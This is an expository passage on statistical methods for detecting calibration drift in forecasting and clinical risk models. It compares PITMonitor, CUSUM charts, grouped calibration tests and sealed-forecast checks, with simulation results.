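PITMonitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM chart instead has a stated average time between false alarms, and it will certainly raise one if the system stays in service long enough. The average can also mislead, because some false alarms come much sooner. In the simulations with an average of over 200 time points, a tenth of the runs had a false alarm within the first 26 to 41 points. If each daily check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a calibrated system has an 84% chance of at least one in a year.

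Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm has a drawback that grows with the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to every question, and the events happen exactly 80% of the time for the first 1,000 questions and exactly 70% of the time after that. All the gamblers in the following table bet as if the true rate were 67%.

| Method | Promise about false alarms | Questions needed after the change |
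|---|---|---|
| One gambler, starting on the day of the change | at most 5% ever | 117 |
| CUSUM chart with an alarm at a wealth of 10,000 | at least 10,000 questions apart on average | 360 |
| Equal shares for gamblers starting at each of 10,000 questions | at most 5% ever | 476 |
| PITMonitor's shares, $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$ | at most 5% ever | 656 |
| One gambler, starting at launch | at most 5% ever | 1,820 |

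The gambler who starts at launch loses almost everything during the 1,000 good questions and has to win it back. Starting new gamblers avoids this, but each has only a small share of the money. With PITMonitor's shares, the gambler who starts at question 1,001 begins with about a millionth of the total and has to multiply that share by 20 million. Equal shares are better for late changes, but the evaluator has to decide in advance when to stop adding gamblers.

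Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each newly started gambler has a chance of at most $1/A$ of ever reaching a wealth of $A$, an alarm set at $A$ gives false alarms at least $A$ questions apart on average. The chart's alarm level of 10,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000 questions between false alarms, while the usual threshold of 20 would guarantee only 20.

A public accusation that a service has lost its calibration is better supported by a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A developer who can investigate an alarm in an afternoon may prefer the chart, because its sensitivity does not decline over time.

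### When the record is long

A long stable record also slows PITMonitor because its gamblers, though they begin at different times, all use the same histogram of every position since launch. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, calculate how much this dilutes the bets. With ten bins, 1,000 stable observations and 50 since the change, the histogram has on average moved only about 5% of the way from uniform to the new pattern. Ding and colleagues therefore give each new gambler an empty histogram as well.

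The ranks also become less informative after a change. Suppose the PIT values are uniform for 1,000 questions and then all fall between 0.8 and 1. At first, each new value ranks in the top fifth, but soon the new values are ranked mostly against each other. After 1,000 of them, their relative ranks are spread between 0.4 and 1, and after 4,000, between 0.16 and 1. If the monitor has not raised an alarm by then, it may never raise one.

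A change is also hard to detect if the record before it is too short. Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal gambler that depends on $\tau n/(\tau+n)$, where $\tau$ is the number of observations before the change and $n$ the number after it. This quantity is never more than the smaller of the two. If a system changes after 50 questions, it stays below 50 however many questions follow, because the evaluator has little evidence of how the system behaved before. A test of whether the system is calibrated now does not have this problem, since it compares the outcomes with the forecasts themselves.

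An evaluator can detect a change somewhat sooner by lowering the threshold of 20, which is usually stricter than necessary. Ding and colleagues simulate many streams without a change, record the highest wealth in each, and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This threshold is valid only for the length of stream they simulated. A threshold taken from other real data may not transfer. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran CUSUM charts on synthetic hospital data to monitor differences in error rates between groups of patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated set of patients they used than on the disease.

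### Repeated tests of a clinical model

An evaluator can also run an ordinary test repeatedly. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) groups patients by predicted risk and looks for smooth patterns in the differences between expected and observed events. To monitor a deployed model, the evaluator keeps only four running totals per group, so adding patients takes almost no time.

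In a simulation, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. With this slope, events forecast at 90% happen about 85% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen about 15% of the time. But when the evaluator tested ten times at the 5% level and acted on the first rejection, the false-alarm rate was 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level on each of ten planned occasions reduced it to 3.0%.

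The totals cover the whole period since deployment, so a recent failure can go unnoticed after a long good record. Any bound on average error has this limitation. Ebrahim suggests restarting the totals every month or quarter, which requires dividing the 5% among the periods.

Bad data may also cause an alarm. Using records from 130 US hospitals, Ebrahim simulated outcomes that matched the model's predictions, then multiplied the number of previous admissions by four for 100 of 34,994 patients. Most of the 100 had no previous admissions, so only about twelve records changed. A standard test that weighs each patient separately then rejected the correct model 45% of the time, while the grouped test with ten groups rejected it 5% of the time. Grouping does not protect against wrongly recorded outcomes, which look the same as miscalibration.

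### Alarms only for dangerous errors

Some users care about overconfidence but not about excessive caution. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes a monitor for them, in which a gambler bets only that the forecaster is overconfident. Suppose a robot gives intervals that should contain its true position 90% of the time, and the gambler bets that they contain it only 80% of the time. Each hit multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 0.89, and each miss doubles it. Intervals that are too wide produce too many hits, so the gambler loses money over time.

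Valentin tested this on a simulated robot that drifted in a way its software did not expect. There were 20 runs of 500 steps for each size of drift:

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard amount | 0 of 20 | none |
| Standard | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the standard amount | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

More drift led to more and earlier alarms, but even with the largest drift the monitor missed the problem in 11 of 20 runs. Valentin takes the absence of alarms at the smallest drift as a sign that false alarms are under control. But the software's assumption was wrong there too, so these runs provide little evidence about false alarms.

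A monitor can also be too sensitive, because with enough data a test of perfect calibration will reject a system whose errors no user would notice. If forecasts understate the spread of outcomes by 3%, a standard test rejects them about half the time after 2,100 outcomes. Valentin therefore recommends stating a tolerance in advance and testing whether the error exceeds it.

For yes/no forecasts with a tolerance of five points, the gambler bets on "no" at the odds of a 75% forecast when the system forecasts 80%. An alarm then means that the system's forecasts are more than five points too high, but it takes longer to come. If the true rate is 70% and the gambler bets according to that rate, growing the stake to 20 times its starting value takes about 468 questions, compared with 106 without the tolerance.

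### Forecasts that change the outcome

Every method so far compares forecasts with outcomes, but people can change the outcomes by acting on the forecasts. Suppose a hospital system correctly forecasts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a complication without extra treatment. Doctors respond by treating 50 of them, which halves those patients' risk. About 30 patients then have the complication instead of 40, so the forecasts seem ten percentage points too high because doctors acted on them.

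Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask when an evaluator can get around this by monitoring only untreated patients. It works if, among patients with the same forecast, treatment does not depend on what would happen without it. The doctors may treat more high-risk patients, as long as they do not pick out those who are sicker than the forecast suggests. (If they also use other information, such as a blood test, the evaluator has to compare patients with the same forecast and the same test result.)

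If the doctors do pick out the sicker patients for treatment, the untreated ones will be healthier than forecast. For example, only 30% of the untreated patients with a 40% forecast might have the complication. Feng and colleagues show that the evaluator can still monitor these patients for a change, as long as this ten-point difference stays constant. A rise from 30% to 40% would then be evidence that calibration has changed. But the evaluator can no longer tell whether the 40% was right to begin with, so this condition supports tests of "unchanged" but not of "calibrated now".

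Constant selection is a strong assumption. Feng and colleagues cite a study of TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, in which clinicians' responses to alerts depended on their earlier experience with the system. In a simulation, the doctors' selection shifted at the same time as the model's calibration and partly hid the calibration change, reducing the chance of detecting it by 30%.

In another simulation, doctors trusted the forecasts too much, treating nearly everyone with a forecast above 50% and almost nobody below it, so the evaluator saw hardly any outcomes for high forecasts. When calibration failed mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with doctors who ignored the forecasts.

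The same can happen with forecasts of world events. A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, and a company that learns its supplier will probably be late may find another one. Feng and colleagues mention withholding recommendations from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. A forecasting service could similarly keep a random sample of its forecasts sealed until the questions resolve. The sealed forecasts cannot affect the outcomes, so they show whether the system is calibrated when nobody acts on its forecasts.

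### Model updates

A forecasting service can change even when the world does not. Its developer may switch to a new language model, the model's supplier may alter it without notice, or the search engine may change. The old record then describes a different system. After an alarm, one of the first questions Franck and colleagues would ask is whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it. They advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on, because the cause of the alarm may matter.

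If the developer announces updates, the evaluator can start a new gambler with each version instead of with each question. With shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the gambler for the third version has to multiply their share by 240, which takes 214 questions instead of 656 in the earlier example. Starting a new gambler with each version also prevents one version's failures from counting against the next.

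An evaluator can check for unannounced updates by giving the system the same questions and saved search results every day and comparing its answers with earlier ones. This can reveal a new model within a day, before the outcomes are known. It can show that the system has changed, but not whether the new version is calibrated.

This is especially difficult for questions that take a long time to resolve. If a service updates its model every three months, none of its one-year forecasts will resolve while the version that made them is still in use, so even a ten-year record of these forecasts contains no outcomes for the current version. An evaluator has to rely on questions that resolve sooner, or assume that the new version makes the same errors as the old one.

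Continual updating can delay an alarm because the model may be correcting itself. In simulations of a large change in the data, Feng and colleagues found that the median alarm came 80 observations later for a model that kept learning than for a fixed one. After a smaller change, fewer than half the runs with a learning model raised an alarm, because the model had often corrected itself before enough evidence accumulated. Users still received poor forecasts before the correction. The outcomes used for monitoring also have to be separate from those used for retraining, or the guarantee on false alarms may fail.

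One study compared fixed and learning versions of a calculator for the risk of nausea after an operation, using records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. Monitoring of the fixed version began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The monitoring chart had started to rise in May, during the first months of the pandemic. By then the mix of patients and the way the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs had changed, and some patients had had Covid, so the alarm alone does not identify the cause. The chart's limits also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. A version retrained after every ten patients caused no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, so the results are not directly comparable.

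### When there is no alarm

The absence of an alarm can mean that calibration is intact, that the monitor tests for the wrong kind of error, or that there are too few outcomes to detect one. Roy and colleagues make this point about audits of clinical models, where the printed result looks the same in all three cases. PITMonitor may also raise no alarm when a large error has been present from the start.

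To conclude more from the absence of an alarm, the evaluator needs to know how often the monitor would miss a real calibration error. They can estimate this by taking the system's own forecasts, simulating outcomes with an error of a chosen size from a chosen date, and counting how many runs produce an alarm. If at least 95% do and the real record produced none, the evaluator can reject that error at the 5% level.

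The CUSUM chart in the earlier table monitors forecasts of 80% and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 10,000. If the true rate drops to 70% and the outcomes are independent, the chart has at least a 95% chance of raising an alarm within 800 questions, by a standard approximation. An evaluator who has seen no alarm can therefore state that the system has not been ten points too high throughout its last 800 resolved forecasts. They cannot rule this out for the last 100, because the chart would usually not raise an alarm that quickly. They also cannot rule out an error of three points, which lowers the sum on average and might never trigger an alarm.

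The statement also covers only forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a service resolves 20 questions a week and each takes three months to resolve, 800 resolved forecasts were made over 40 weeks, and the most recent is already three months old.
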